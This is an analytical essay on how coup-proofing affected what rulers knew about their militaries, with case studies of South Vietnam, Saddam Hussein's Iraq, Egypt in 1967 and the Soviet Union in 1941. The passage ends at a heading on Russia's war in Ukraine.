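Coup-proofing often gives rulers direct contact with field commanders and several separate sources of reports, which weakens the view that it always leaves them ignorant. President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam set up a personal chain of command from his palace to corps and division commanders, bypassing the defense department and the general staff. He and Thieu also kept separate chains of command for the airborne troops, the marines and the rangers. In principle, these arrangements should have brought more bad news to the palace.

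Divided commands also make it harder for commanders to learn from each other. Suppose three corps commanders each need 300 trucks for an offensive, and each knows that the army's reserve has 300. All three truthfully report that the trucks they need are available. The ruler concludes that all three corps can move at once, but there are only enough trucks for one. The commanders would discover the problem within minutes if they talked to each other, but a ruler who fears plots may not let them.

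South Vietnam came close to this situation. Talmadge reports that Diem's secret party had so many informers on senior commanders' staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their staffs. Thieu's government later banned even informal communication among officers. Someone at the palace could still have compared the separate reports, but would have needed the time and skill of a general staff.

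Much of this evidence comes from American advisers and from South Vietnamese officers speaking after their defeat, and both groups had reasons to blame the regime. It shows that reports were obstructed, but not what Diem or Thieu wrongly believed. Talmadge's comparison with North Vietnam is more persuasive. Politicians intervened heavily in both armies, but the North's one-party government had little fear of a coup and generally organized its army for conventional war. In Talmadge's scheme, that includes encouraging officers to share information. South Vietnam's 1st Division, stationed near the northern border, was organized in much the same way. Political control of an army therefore does not have to block reports, and national culture is unlikely to explain the difference.

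### Telling the causes apart

The best evidence comes from comparing what officers reported with what they knew. If a commander told the ruler that all his tanks ran but wrote in his diary that half were broken, he concealed the truth. If the diary is as wrong as the report, he judged badly or perhaps deceived himself. If the army, air force and supply records were each correct but the plan based on them was impossible, the likely cause is fragmentation.

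Without such records, the pattern of errors offers some clues to their cause. Concealment should produce errors that lean toward what the ruler wants to hear. An officer with poor judgment should err in both directions, and about as often on matters the ruler does not care about as on those he does. Fragmentation should do the most damage where several commands must work together, as in air support or the timing of a joint attack. These clues are imperfect, since an incompetent officer may also be eager to please.

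If a ruler stopped punishing officers for reporting bad news and they believed him, concealment could decline within weeks. Poor judgment would persist until he replaced or retrained the officers, and information would stay fragmented until he let commanders talk to each other.

### Whether rival agencies help

The generals of a single unified army may agree on a false story to tell the ruler. Spies and duplicate agencies make this harder, so a ruler who divides the security forces may be better informed. Under the concealment condition, an officer hides a problem when reporting it is riskier than hiding it. Suppose a rival agency starts inspecting tank parks, raising an officer's risk of exposure from 10 to 40 percent. His risk from candor is still 30 percent, so he now does better by telling the truth. The army's own reports improve, even if the ruler never reads the agency's.

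However, informers can also make candor more dangerous. If the same agency denounces gloomy officers as defeatists, raising the risk from candor to 50 percent, officers are again better off hiding bad news. The effect of informers therefore depends largely on what the ruler asks them to look for. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town* notes that political officers train to spot suspicious behavior in their units. A political officer could also report that the fuel depots are empty, but he is trained to look for plotters.

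Rival agencies may be less independent than they look. They serve the same ruler, so a subject that is dangerous for one to raise is usually dangerous for the others. They may also copy each other. If the second chain of command in the earlier example copies the first chain's report half the time, the chance that bad news gets through falls from 65 to 53 percent. The ruler may also mistake two matching reports for independent confirmation.

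Putkaradze simulated a ruler with ten advisers and found that having more advisers did not help. Their lies grew at different rates, but on average they hid nearly the whole shortfall. When the advisers exchanged views, they formed clusters that told similar stories, and the deception kept growing. But all the advisers in this model distort the truth in the same direction, and none gains by exposing another, so the model leaves out the main reason for having rivals. The simulated ruler also averages what he hears, while a more suspicious one might notice that his advisers increasingly disagree and ask why.

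Competing agencies may try to outdo each other in pleasing the ruler. Prendergast's argument suggests that when a ruler cannot check a report, the agency closest to the ruler's own opinion will look the most competent, so adding agencies only adds to the number trying to guess that opinion. An agency can gain by being right if the facts soon come out. Rival agencies are therefore most likely to help with things that an outsider can count or that events quickly reveal, such as how many tanks run or whether a town has fallen. They are less likely to help a ruler judge how the army would perform in a future war.

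## Iraq under Saddam Hussein

Iraq is probably the best-documented case of a ruler whose coup-proofing left him misinformed about his own army. After the 2003 invasion, American researchers questioned Saddam Hussein's generals and read his government's papers, which outsiders can rarely do with such a secretive regime. They found a great many false reports, but also warnings that Saddam heard and rejected, and mistaken beliefs about the United States that he seems to have formed largely by himself. Coup-proofing explains the false reports fairly well, but only partly explains the rejected warnings and mistaken beliefs.

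### The evidence

The most detailed source is the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a study of the Iraqi side of the 2003 war. Kevin Woods and a small team spent two years preparing it for the US military, using interviews with Iraqi commanders and thousands of official documents and recordings. More evidence comes from the 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons. It is often called the Duelfer Report, after Charles Duelfer, who led the search.

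The officers had obvious reasons to blame Saddam. They had lost a war, many were in American custody, and some hoped for better treatment or feared prosecution. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis records that they also blamed each other. Saddam's personal secretary said that Saddam did not know how weak the army was, while other officials accused the secretary of helping to deceive him. The defense minister complained that Saddam's son Qusay knew nothing about war, and a corps commander complained that the defense minister had given up his judgment to stay in favor. The witnesses agree that bad news did not reach Saddam, but they tend to blame someone else for blocking it.

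Much of the detail comes from Lieutenant General Raad Hamdani, who commanded the II Corps of the Republican Guard. The researchers interviewed him for more than 20 hours over five sessions and found him honest. But in his account he is usually the officer who saw the truth when others did not, so it deserves some caution. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis checked witnesses' statements against other interviews and battlefield records where it could, and otherwise relied on US government experts to judge who was truthful.

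Tapes and papers from before the invasion do not have this problem, because nobody made them for American readers. But only 15 percent of the captured documents had been translated into English by August 2006, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses. PBS (2004) also reports that Saddam's government was careful to avoid keeping written records. The tapes are good evidence of what Saddam heard at meetings, but much weaker evidence of what the speakers believed, because people flattered him.

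### Who could report to whom

Saddam was president, prime minister, party leader and commander in chief. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the Republican Guard, the Special Republican Guard, two militias, four intelligence agencies and the agency that developed weapons all reported directly to him. He was therefore almost the only person in Iraq who could combine their information.

Saddam stationed these forces in rings according to how much he trusted them. The regular army was farthest from the capital and the Republican Guard was closer. Only the Special Republican Guard, about 15,000 men, could enter Baghdad. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis reports that Saddam would not even let his army have maps of the city, so the generals who might have to defend it could not study how to do so. The head of the Special Republican Guard said he had no contact with any other force. The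 commander of the Republican Guard's I Corps had to send scouts to find the Iraqi units beside him. Two of Hamdani's divisions got their missions directly from headquarters in Baghdad, and officially he could not ask them what those missions were.

In March 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, Shia in the south and Kurds in the north rebelled, and Saddam built militias to crush the next revolt. His son Uday was closely involved with one of them, the Fedayeen Saddam, formed in October 1994. Its 1998 rules, which the Joint Center for Operational Analysis found among the militia's papers, required the execution of any section commander whose section was defeated and any platoon commander who had two sections defeated. The rules also prescribed death for hiding security information, and other Fedayeen punishments included cutting out liars' tongues. But a commander who already faced execution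 for a defeat had little to lose by reporting a victory instead.

The Al-Quds Army was a much larger part-time militia. Saddam's advisers said it had seven million members, but the best estimate is that about 500,000 people joined. The defense ministry had to supply its weapons but had no control over it, because its orders came from the president's office. During the invasion, a military adviser inspected a sector that was supposed to have 30,000 Al-Quds fighters and found fewer than 10 percent of them. Local officials told him that the rest were at home or changing shifts and would soon return. Another adviser told the Joint Center for Operational Analysis that the party officials in command would not listen to military advisers, so the people best able to judge the militia had little influence on reports about it.

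Saddam also divided the country into four regions after American and British bombing in December 1998, and gave each to a political loyalist. He wanted to be able to put down revolts if bombing cut communications with Baghdad. He confirmed the arrangement by decree on 15 March 2003, days before the invasion. As a result, reports on the fighting along the Euphrates reached Baghdad from party politicians instead of professional officers. The defense minister, Sultan Hashim Ahmad, said he became in effect an assistant to Qusay who only collected information and passed it on. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis judged wartime reports through military and security channels mixed in quality, and those through political channels almost uniformly bad.

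Senior commanders had at least five security organizations watching them. Hamdani invited all the spies to his staff meetings, including the ones he was not supposed to know about, because a spy who missed a meeting might report it as a secret one. Nobody at such a meeting could safely discuss the army's weaknesses. The security services could not easily correct each other, because a 1996 directive from Saddam forbade their employees to communicate with other services without a direct order from him or his secretary.

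Saddam's relatives held many of the most sensitive posts. His son Qusay supervised the Republican Guard, although his only military experience was a short stay at the front in 1984. The head of the Special Republican Guard, Barzan Abd al-Ghafur, was Saddam's cousin. The defense minister said that Barzan lacked the intelligence to threaten the regime and the courage to join anyone else's plot.

But a relative could also have more freedom to find things out. The commander of the Guard's Al-Nida Division, whose father was reportedly a cousin of Saddam, trained his troops largely as he wished and contacted other division commanders during the war to learn what was happening. The commander of the Baghdad Division could move only small units without permission. When the Joint Center for Operational Analysis asked the Al-Nida commander why he had more freedom, he said that he was a Tikriti, from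 Saddam's home area, and the others were not. Appointing relatives may sometimes improve information, because a ruler has less reason to isolate officers he trusts. Air attacks and desertion still reduced the Al-Nida Division from 13,000 men to about 1,000 without it fighting American ground troops.

### The war with Iran

Saddam invaded Iran in September 1980. He made the decision at a holiday resort without consulting his advisers, according to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis. At the time, Iraq had serious internal security problems and few serious foreign enemies. Bharadvaj and Woods, summarizing Talmadge's work, write that Iraq had therefore organized its army to prevent a coup, and then found that this army could not win. Saddam was also slow to mobilize. The Modern War Institute's *Not Just Desert Storm and the Yom Kippur War* puts the call-up at about 30,000 conscripts a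 year until 1985, from an annual class of around 135,000, and links the low number to Saddam's wish to keep control at home.

Candor was dangerous even when Saddam asked for it. At a low point in 1982, he asked his ministers for honest advice, and the health minister suggested that he step down until peace came. Saddam had him taken away at once, and the next day the minister's wife received his body in pieces. This account comes from a later head of Iraq's weapons-development agency, who was a relative of the minister, and some of the details may be exaggerated. But if other officials believed the story, it would have been enough to discourage them from answering honestly.

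The army fought much better near the end of the war with Iran. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, argues that existing theories can't explain this, because they predict that a heavily coup-proofed personalist regime will fight badly throughout. She attributes the improvement to a change in the threats Saddam perceived. After Iran captured the Fao peninsula in 1986, losing the war began to look at least as dangerous to him as his own officers. In Talmadge's account, he then loosened his controls in selected units, allowing them more training and initiative and promoting more officers on merit. Iraqi forces retook Fao in about two days in April 1988, and the war ended that summer.

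Commanders cannot carry out an attack like that without telling each other their plans and positions, so the units involved very likely shared information more freely. It is less clear that Saddam himself heard more bad news. He could have let his best divisions coordinate with each other without becoming any more tolerant of disagreement himself.

Iraq's war with Iran provides some of the strongest evidence that coup-proofing matters, because the army's performance changed while the ruler, the country and the culture stayed the same. But the loosening of coup-proofing was probably one of several causes. The Institute for Defense Analyses (2015) finds that the length and cost of the war forced both sides to learn. Iraq also used chemical weapons heavily, and PBS reports from Duelfer's findings that Saddam and his advisers believed weapons of mass destruction had helped them win.

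Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* argues that threats and military practices can vary within a single regime as well as between regimes. Events in Iraq after the uprisings of 1991 support this. Saddam again feared his own people and officers most. According to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis, the uprisings made a deeper impression on him than the defeat in Kuwait. The regime executed six of the regular army's 20 division commanders on conspiracy charges and severely limited training and unit movements.

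### What Saddam was not told

Hamdani dates the worst of the lying to 1996 and 1997, when, he says, "everyone started lying." In one of his examples, the air force was about to report in late December 1995 that it would be finished by the end of 1996 because it lacked parts and training. Saddam had just reacted angrily to another pessimistic presentation, so the air force told him instead that its capability would increase by that date.

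At the end of 2000, Saddam learned that about seventy military vehicles did not work, and he told his son Qusay to solve the problem. Mechanics received money for repairs and presented two neat rows of freshly painted vehicles. When an inspector asked for drivers to move them across the vehicle park, none of the vehicles would start. Qusay had already told his father that they were working, so he ordered that nobody inform Saddam. An official recounted this to American interviewers, and the Joint Center for Operational Analysis treats it as evidence that even Saddam's son was afraid to bring him bad news. It also shows the limits of filling posts with family, since Saddam had a trusted supervisor and a separate inspection but still did not learn the result.

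Exercises did not reliably expose such problems. In November 2002 the defense minister sent Saddam a letter that, among many compliments, described an exercise called Golden Falcon as the widest and most successful of its kind. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis found no sign that the two army corps involved had carried out any significant field maneuvers.

Officials also made false reports about new weapons. The Military Industrialization Commission, which developed and produced arms, listed more than 170 research projects in its 2002–2003 report. A senior official said that its leaders accepted projects they knew to be impossible and later faked plans and designs to show progress. The commission promised the navy boats and missiles, but a former navy commander said that after three years there were no boats. Saddam also supported inventors from outside the commission. In late 2002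 he ordered it to give a young hacker whatever he needed to infect American reconnaissance satellites with a virus. Professors who exaggerated their results could receive money and cars, which gave them a reason to mislead Saddam even without any threat.

According to PBS, Duelfer found that between 1991 and 2003 Saddam chose not to possess banned weapons in militarily significant amounts. Because he made that choice himself, he would have known that Iraq had no large stock of them. The false reports are better evidence that he overestimated what Iraq's engineers would soon deliver than that officials deceived him about what Iraq already had.

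There is also good evidence that Saddam knew about some of the military's weaknesses. About two months before the invasion, he decided that the air force would not fight. Its commander told interviewers that Saddam considered its aircraft too few and too poor to be useful against the coalition. Crews hid them in palm groves or buried them in sand. If Saddam had believed the optimistic report of 1995, he no longer believed it by then.

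### What he was told and rejected

Nizar al-Khazraji, the army chief of staff, had not known of the plan to invade Kuwait. Soon after the invasion in August 1990, he wrote two reports concluding that war with the United States was inevitable and that Iraq would lose. By his own account, he began presenting them at a meeting on 18 September, but Saddam grew angry and ended the meeting before he had finished. Saddam, who later dismissed him, had received an accurate assessment from his most senior army officer four months before the fighting started and did not act on it.

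In October 1994 Saddam called in his Republican Guard commanders to announce a second invasion of Kuwait. The Guard's overall commander said his forces could easily do it, but several division commanders gently warned that they were not ready to fight the Americans. Saddam replied that they were thinking about losses, while he saw war as a spiritual battle. He reportedly considered imprisoning the officer who objected most, but only warned him not to read so much. Iraqi troops moved toward the border anyway, and Saddam pulled them back only after tens of thousands of American soldiers had arrived in Kuwait.

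Hamdani gave a similar warning at a military conference on 23 December 1995. He argued that American aircraft and satellites could find and destroy any large formation, so Iraq should give up its heavy armored forces and prepare light infantry for guerrilla war. Saddam answered angrily that if Hamdani were right, the officers in the room would all be dead. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis suspects that his anger was partly an act. Saddam could not admit in public that Iraq had lost in 1991, but he ordered studies of how other countries had fought the Americans, and a senior Vietnamese officer came to Iraq secretly that year to exchange experience. Saddam may have taken Hamdani's point more seriously than he showed.

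Other speakers had planned to say much the same thing, but Hamdani says that the public humiliation frightened them and they changed their reports. A ruler who publicly humiliates an officer for giving a warning is unlikely to get many more, even if he quietly accepts that one.

Disagreeing with Saddam was easier for some people than for others. In 2002 he drafted a speech saying that the United States would not attack because it had already achieved its aims in the region. Tariq Aziz, one of his oldest political associates, thought this was wrong and carefully persuaded him to remove some of the language. But Saddam returned to the theme in public a month before the war, so Aziz apparently had not convinced him.

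### What he believed about the United States

Saddam's most damaging mistake was believing that the Americans would not invade and march to Baghdad. He had forbidden his intelligence agencies to analyze American politics, so the idea did not come from them. On a tape from the fall of 1990, he tells his advisers that when the agencies run out of hard facts, they just draw conclusions from newspapers, which he can do himself. The agencies could still collect facts, but nobody had the job of telling him that his interpretation was wrong.

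Saddam drew his conclusions about the United States mostly from real events. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit an American warship, the USS Stark, and the United States responded with a diplomatic note. In 1991 the Americans stopped short of destroying his regime. They left Somalia after losing 19 soldiers by his count, and fought Serbia over Kosovo from the air. When Iraqi agents plotted to kill former President George H. W. Bush in 1993, President Clinton responded by firing missiles at an intelligence headquarters at night, when it was nearly empty. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis notes that Saddam knew the United States had answered his provocations since 1991 with air strikes.

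Saddam judged this record by his own experience of war. He considered the 58,000 American deaths in Vietnam few because Iraq's losses in the 1986 battle for Fao alone were 51,000 or more, according to Hamdani's memoirs. The Institute for Defense Analyses finds that he partly equated military effectiveness with the casualties his forces suffered. A country that avoided casualties would therefore have looked weak to him, though the United States might have avoided them because it had better ways to fight.

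Aziz said that Saddam also counted on France and Russia, which had valuable contracts in Iraq, to stop an invasion through the United Nations. In October 2002 Iraq's ambassador in Moscow reported that Russian intelligence contacts had told him that President Putin clearly opposed any attack. According to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, a newspaper account of the Duelfer findings, Saddam also believed that Washington's main interest was containing Iran, not toppling him.

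Fear helped to keep these beliefs in place. On a tape from about 1995, a minister predicts that the Americans will use air strikes instead of troops because of their experience in Somalia. Saddam held the same view. After the war, the director of military intelligence said that most knowledgeable Iraqis outside the inner circle had secretly expected an occupation. If he was right, Saddam could have heard a better forecast from his own officials. But the officials may have exaggerated their foresight afterward, and others sincerely shared Saddam's mistake. The air force commander said that he had expected the Americans to conduct some operations in the south and then go home, as in 1991. Saddam had also dismissed Khazraji's warning in 1990, so more candor might not have changed his mind.

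In 2003 Saddam expected to survive the war, and he still worried about an internal revolt first and Iran second. So he kept the bridges standing and did not flood the south, because he expected to need the roads to move troops against rebels. He left the oil fields intact to pay for the regime after the war.

### The plan of 18 December 2002

Until late 2002, Iraq's generals had a fairly conventional plan for defending against an invasion. Border guards and the regular army would meet the enemy first, with Republican Guard divisions behind them, and the surviving units would fall back to lines along the rivers. In October 2002 the defense minister, the army chief of staff and two corps commanders met in Kirkuk to test the northern part of the plan on a sand table, and recommended some changes.

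On 18 December the Republican Guard's chief of staff, Sayf al-Din al-Rawi, called the Guard's commanders together and presented a different plan, which Hamdani later described to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis. A wall map showed Baghdad surrounded by four colored rings. The innermost was red, with a blue one about 10 kilometers farther out, a black one about 7 kilometers beyond that, and a yellow one for reconnaissance troops. The Hammurabi Division would defend the north of the city, the Medina Division the south and the Al-Nida Division the east, while special forces and the Special Republican Guard held the west. When the Americans reached the first ring, all the units would withdraw to the next one at the same time, on Saddam's order. They would repeat this until they reached the red ring, where they would fight to the death.

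The plan required the divisions to withdraw at the same time, which would be difficult. A division that left early would expose its neighbors' flanks, and one that left late might find the enemy on three sides. The commanders would have to know each other's positions from hour to hour and agree on who would use which bridge, all while under air attack. Saddam had spent years preventing this kind of contact, and security rules kept most commanders from coordinating with neighboring units even in peacetime.

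Several officers objected mildly. The plan took no account of the rivers and bridges around Baghdad, overrated the troops' training and strength, and assumed that such a simple scheme would be easy to control. It also relied on the Americans wearing themselves out before they arrived. Hamdani added that nobody yet knew how the attack would come, and that massing forces around cities would not help against air power. Qusay replied that Saddam had already signed the plan and that nothing would change. The defense minister, whom other officers regarded as one of Iraq's best soldiers, kept silent when more junior officers raised concerns.

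Qusay stopped these objections from going any further, and there is no evidence that Saddam ever heard them. He might have rejected them if he had. According to Hamdani, some Guard commanders resolved that same month to tell Saddam the truth about the army's readiness, but Saddam's secretary met them beforehand and told them to make him happy, and they lied again.

Hamdani may have made the plan sound stranger than it was. Another Iraqi general said that concentric defensive lines were standard doctrine at the army's staff school and came originally from Sandhurst, the British military academy. Fighting close to the cities had also been proposed before. At a meeting in 1995, Izzat Ibrahim al-Duri, a senior member of the regime, argued for keeping units near them, though he warned that outsiders could more easily influence soldiers stationed there. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis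 notes that after 1991 the regime often held long debates about how to use the army. Iraqi leaders could evidently discuss military problems, provided nobody questioned a decision Saddam had already made. The new plan's worst feature may have been that it left commanders only three months to prepare.

### Reports during the invasion

The invasion began on 20 March 2003. The next day, the southern regional command reported that a counterattack by the 11th Infantry Division had destroyed six enemy tanks for the loss of one. By then most of the division had dissolved, according to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis. On 25 March a Fedayeen unit claimed to have destroyed 42 tanks and 49 armored personnel carriers near Karbala. On 30 March Saddam's secretary told the foreign minister to inform France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal.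 American tanks were then about a hundred miles south of Baghdad, refueling and rearming for the final advance.

Some of the optimism rested on true information. Local party officials correctly reported that they still held the southern cities, which the Americans were bypassing. On 28 March the Central Euphrates command reported that an enemy force had advanced toward Diwaniyah and that Al-Quds fighters had driven it back. The report gave the correct time and place, but the Americans had smashed the militia and then changed direction. Anyone in Baghdad who expected the Americans to besiege each city could easily have read such reports as a series of victories.

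Officers nearer the fighting sometimes understood it better. A retired naval commander serving as a regional adviser could see American armor outside Samawah from the roof of a hospital in the city, and he knew supply columns were moving north behind it. He could have concluded that the main force was already on its way to Baghdad, but no such analysis went up the chain of command. Baghdad had dismissed the regional governor and was about to reinstate him, so for part of this time the adviser had lost contact with the governor and did not know who was in charge.

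Iraqi military intelligence overestimated the coalition forces in the western desert, which were lightly armed special operations patrols. On the first day, it lost at least 34 small observation posts, many of them near Jordan. Over the following days, its log recorded large groups of enemy armor in the desert, including about sixty tanks and other armored vehicles on 25 March. Russian sources also told Baghdad that an American division was on its way to Jordan. Saddam became convinced that the main attack would come from Jordan.

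The most likely causes of this mistake are that the observers saw little before they lost their posts, the coalition was trying to mislead them, and Baghdad could not weigh their reports against those from the south. Fear of Saddam is a less likely cause, since officers who wanted to please him would hardly have invented an armored force on an undefended border. Coup-proofing probably contributed to Baghdad's difficulty in weighing the reports, but even a well-informed government might have been confused. Even Hamdani, who correctly expected the main attack through a gap near Karbala, mistook a Marine feint farther east for a major advance.

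Hamdani later described a meeting on 2 April at which the defense minister delivered a message from Saddam. Saddam believed that the fighting of the past two weeks had been a trick and that the real attack would come from Jordan. Hamdani objected that the main American force was about to take Karbala and would then seize a bridge over the Euphrates. Qusay let him make his case, which suggests that officers could sometimes voice disagreement. He then asked the other generals for their opinions. The defense minister did not know whether Hamdani was right but thought that they should obey, and the army chief of staff said that they must all be completely with Saddam.

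The foreign ministry sent Saddam a memorandum the same day, passing on Russian information that the largest American concentration was near Karbala. It is unclear whether Qusay had seen it. He ordered the Al-Nida Division to help block the imaginary attack from Jordan, and gave Hamdani permission to destroy the bridge. Moments later, an officer called to say that the bridge was already under attack, but the other generals did not believe the report. That night the Guard's chief of staff thought that the bridge was down and that helicopters must be carrying the American tanks across the river, although no helicopter in the American force could lift a tank.

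Hamdani's counterattack at the bridge failed early on 3 April. Accurate news eventually reached Saddam through his commanders and Western satellite television. Aziz said that by 6 April Saddam seemed to know that the regime was coming to an end. Late that night Saddam met his sons and senior commanders in a safe house in Baghdad and began giving orders to units that no longer existed.

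## Egypt, the Soviet Union, Russia and China compared

Saddam Hussein received false reports and also rejected true ones, so Iraq alone cannot show how much of a ruler's ignorance comes from coup-proofing. Four other cases help separate the causes. President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt entered the 1967 war with his army under the command of a friend who had become almost as powerful as he was. Joseph Stalin received accurate warnings of Germany's 1941 attack but did not believe them. Russian generals have twice told Vladimir Putin that they hold the Ukrainian city of Kupiansk, and outsiders disagree about whether he believes them. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has removed nearly all of his top generals in peacetime, when no battle can test what the remaining officers say.

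### Distorted reports, rejected reports and lies

A ruler who says something false about a war may have received a false report, may have disbelieved a true one, or may be lying. Coup-proofing most directly explains false reports. It can also explain disbelief, if the ruler distrusts his officers so much that he thinks their warnings are part of a plot. It does not explain lies, which leaders of secure democracies tell too.

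These explanations need different evidence. To show that officers distorted information, researchers must compare what the officers reported with what they knew. Showing that a ruler rejected a report requires the report itself and some sign that he read it, such as a note in the margin. A ruler's orders may reveal that he is lying. If he announces that a city has fallen but keeps ordering his troops to capture it, he probably knows that it has not.

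Rejection can also lead to distortion. Suppose an intelligence chief receives ten warnings of an attack each month, passes them all on, and gets a reprimand every time. After a few months he passes on only the two that he cannot safely withhold. The ruler now receives distorted reports because he rejected accurate ones, and he could have rejected them even if he had not feared a coup.

### Egypt in 1967

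On 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft approached Egypt from the Mediterranean, flying low to avoid radar, and attacked the Egyptian air force on the ground. Country Studies' *The June 1967 War* reports that they destroyed 300 combat aircraft within three hours, including all 30 of Egypt's long-range bombers. Egypt had trained intensively and acquired new Soviet weapons over the previous eleven years, and there had been many signs that an attack was coming.

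A few hours before the 1967 war, Nasser asked Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, who commanded the armed forces, whether they were ready. Amer replied that everything was fully prepared, according to Al Majalla's *Did Abdel Nasser's right-hand man commit suicide, or was he killed?* Al Majalla's *The 1967 Naksa relived through the memoirs of Abdel Nasser’s top generals* gives nearly the same answer but places the conversation a few days before the war.

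A ruler who feared a coup would want an old and trusted friend like Amer in that post, but giving a friend the army also made him powerful. The biographical article *Abdel Hakim Amer* records that after the Suez war of 1956, Amer complained that Nasser had brought on a needless war and then made the army take the blame for how it ended. In 1961, when Amer was Nasser's representative in Syria, rebels there detained him and sent him back to Cairo. He nevertheless became first vice-president in March 1964, with the power to rule for 60 days if Nasser was incapacitated.

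Nasser later explained the defeat much like the loyalty-competence trade-off does. Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, reports that he blamed the appointment of unqualified people to sensitive military posts under the pretext of "security." His example was the air force commander, Sedky Mahmoud, who kept his job despite a reputation since 1956 for crumpling under pressure.

Rulers seldom admit this, but Nasser had obvious reasons to blame others for appointments made while he was president. His complaint also suggests that he saw security as an excuse for patronage. If Amer gave posts to his own friends, the appointments may have protected Amer from Nasser more than Nasser from the army. This inference points to a problem that formal models of loyalty largely leave out. In those models the ruler picks his own subordinates, but in practice rulers often leave most appointments to one trusted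 man, who can pick officers loyal to himself.

It is less clear that Amer deliberately deceived Nasser. Al Majalla calls his assurance a bluff. But Abdul Latif al-Baghdadi, Nasser's deputy, recalled that when he visited army headquarters on the first day of the war, Amer told him nobody could be sure how many planes Egypt had lost, because nobody knew exactly how many it had. If Baghdadi remembered correctly, even an honest officer could not have given Nasser an accurate count that day. Later figures also disagree, with Al Majalla putting the first day's losses at over 150, roughly half of Country Studies' number. A commander who does not know the size of his air force could sincerely believe that it is ready. Nasser recalled a belief that Egypt could take on Israel and even the US Sixth Fleet.

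Nasser also said that he had warned Mahmoud to expect an Israeli strike on the airfields, probably on Monday. The attack came on a Monday, and the Israeli planes reached the bases undetected. In this account, the ruler was better informed than his air force commander, who ignored him. Nasser may have embellished the story afterward, as Iraqi officials may have done after 2003. But if it is broadly true, more candid reports would not have saved the aircraft, though an air force commander who took orders seriously might have.

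During the 1967 war, Egyptians heard news of victories while their army was losing. The Moshe Dayan Center describes a 1992 play by Lenin al-Ramly whose young hero is carried away by this news from the start of the war until 9 June, when people come out into the streets. The play was written 25 years later, so it shows how Egyptians remember the war but doesn't establish what officers told Nasser. Amer ordered a general retreat on the morning of 6 June, so the high command was not acting as if it were winning, and the victory news may have been ordinary wartime propaganda.

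Fear of the army could explain why Nasser left Amer in command for so long. Time's *Egypt*, published later in 1967, after Amer's death, reported that the army was still full of men loyal to Amer and that Nasser had arrested hundreds of officers and civilians. But by then Nasser had lost a war and had much more to fear from his officers. The evidence that he feared a coup in the years before June 1967 is weaker, and friendship would also explain some of his patience. Coup-proofing probably contributed to Egypt's defeat, but mainly by giving Nasser a commander he could not easily control or replace.

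### The Soviet Union in 1941

Stalin's purge of the Soviet military began in May 1937. Global Village Space's *An overview of Operation Barbarossa* reports that the British historian Evan Mawdsley thought the purge played "a most important part" in the disaster that followed the German invasion of 22 June 1941. It also says that writers have tended to exaggerate the extent of the purges in an army that had 142,000 commanders and commissars (political officers) in 1937. The army's poor performance against much smaller Finnish forces in the winter of 1939–40 was clear evidence of the damage the purge had done.

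So Stalin had good reason to know that his army was weak. He misjudged whether and when Germany would attack, and his information about that came mostly from spies abroad rather than from frightened commanders at home.

David Murphy, a former CIA specialist on the Soviet Union, argues that Stalin knew virtually everything for many months before the German invasion. Publishers Weekly's review of his book, *What Stalin Knew*, mentions detailed reports of the invasion plans from Soviet spies in the German government, warnings from Britain and the United States, and sightings of millions of German soldiers moving east. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, concludes from published Soviet documents that the country's intelligence sources performed very well, even though the purges had devastated its intelligence operations.

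The clearest evidence that Stalin rejected accurate reports is a note he wrote on one of them. On 17 April 1941, a Soviet intelligence officer in Prague reported that Germany would attack in the second half of June. His source was a high-ranking German officer who worked under cover as chief engineer at the Skoda plants and whom Moscow already fully trusted. Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?* recounts that Stalin sent the report back with a note in red pencil calling it an "English provocation."

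Stalin had some reasons to doubt the warnings. Britain was already fighting Germany and would have gained from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union, so he could easily read a British warning as an attempt to start one. The Germans were also trying to deceive him, and many of the warnings had already proved wrong. A separate Weapons and Warfare article counts at least fourteen specific attack dates in the reports on his desk, beginning with March 1941. By 21 June all but two of the predictions had expired, one of an attack on 21 or 22 June and the other of an attack between 22 and 25 June. In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, a speaker says that Stalin received reports of a June attack alongside others that dismissed such reports as a British trick to draw him into the war.

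An invented example shows how even a careful reader could discount so many warnings. Suppose Stalin saw a 20 percent chance of an attack that summer, and each source would warn of an attack 90 percent of the time if one was coming and, because of rumors and deception, 60 percent of the time if it was not. A single warning would then raise the chance only to 27 percent, while ten independent warnings would raise it to about 94 percent. But if Stalin believed that British agents were behind all ten, they would count for little more than one, and he would still think an attack unlikely. On this reading, his main mistake was to suspect that reports from separate sources had a common origin.

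A good intelligence chief could have shown Stalin which reports were independent. Stalin had dismissed Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence and the hero of Murphy's book, in July 1940. According to HistoryNet's review of the book, Proskurov's successor, Filipp Golikov, tried to support Stalin's views by writing off warnings of an invasion as British or German disinformation. Officials withheld some intelligence from Stalin and altered other reports to fit his conviction that Hitler would defeat Britain before turning east. Soviet military intelligence stations in Eastern Europe also sent Moscow some false reports.

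Stalin's information was therefore partly distorted, but his refusal to believe undistorted reports seems to have been the larger problem. The Prague report reached him intact from a source his own services trusted, and he still dismissed it. Golikov's distortions mostly confirmed what Stalin already believed, so without them he might have been less certain but reached the same conclusion.

It is hard to attribute this failure to fear of a coup. Stalin distrusted Britain and misread Hitler's plans, and he could have made both mistakes without suspecting his own officers. Even the purges of 1937–38 may not have come from such a fear, since Stalin also purged many civilians who commanded no troops.

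The purges may still have mattered indirectly. Golikov knew what could happen to officers who displeased Stalin, and this probably affected what he wrote, although that is an inference. The army's weakness may also have encouraged wishful thinking. Gateway to Russia notes that the Soviet Union needed more time to prepare and would have found a German attack in 1942 much more convenient. A ruler who has damaged his own army has more reason to hope that nobody attacks it, and this hope could bias his judgment even if every report he reads is accurate.

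### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

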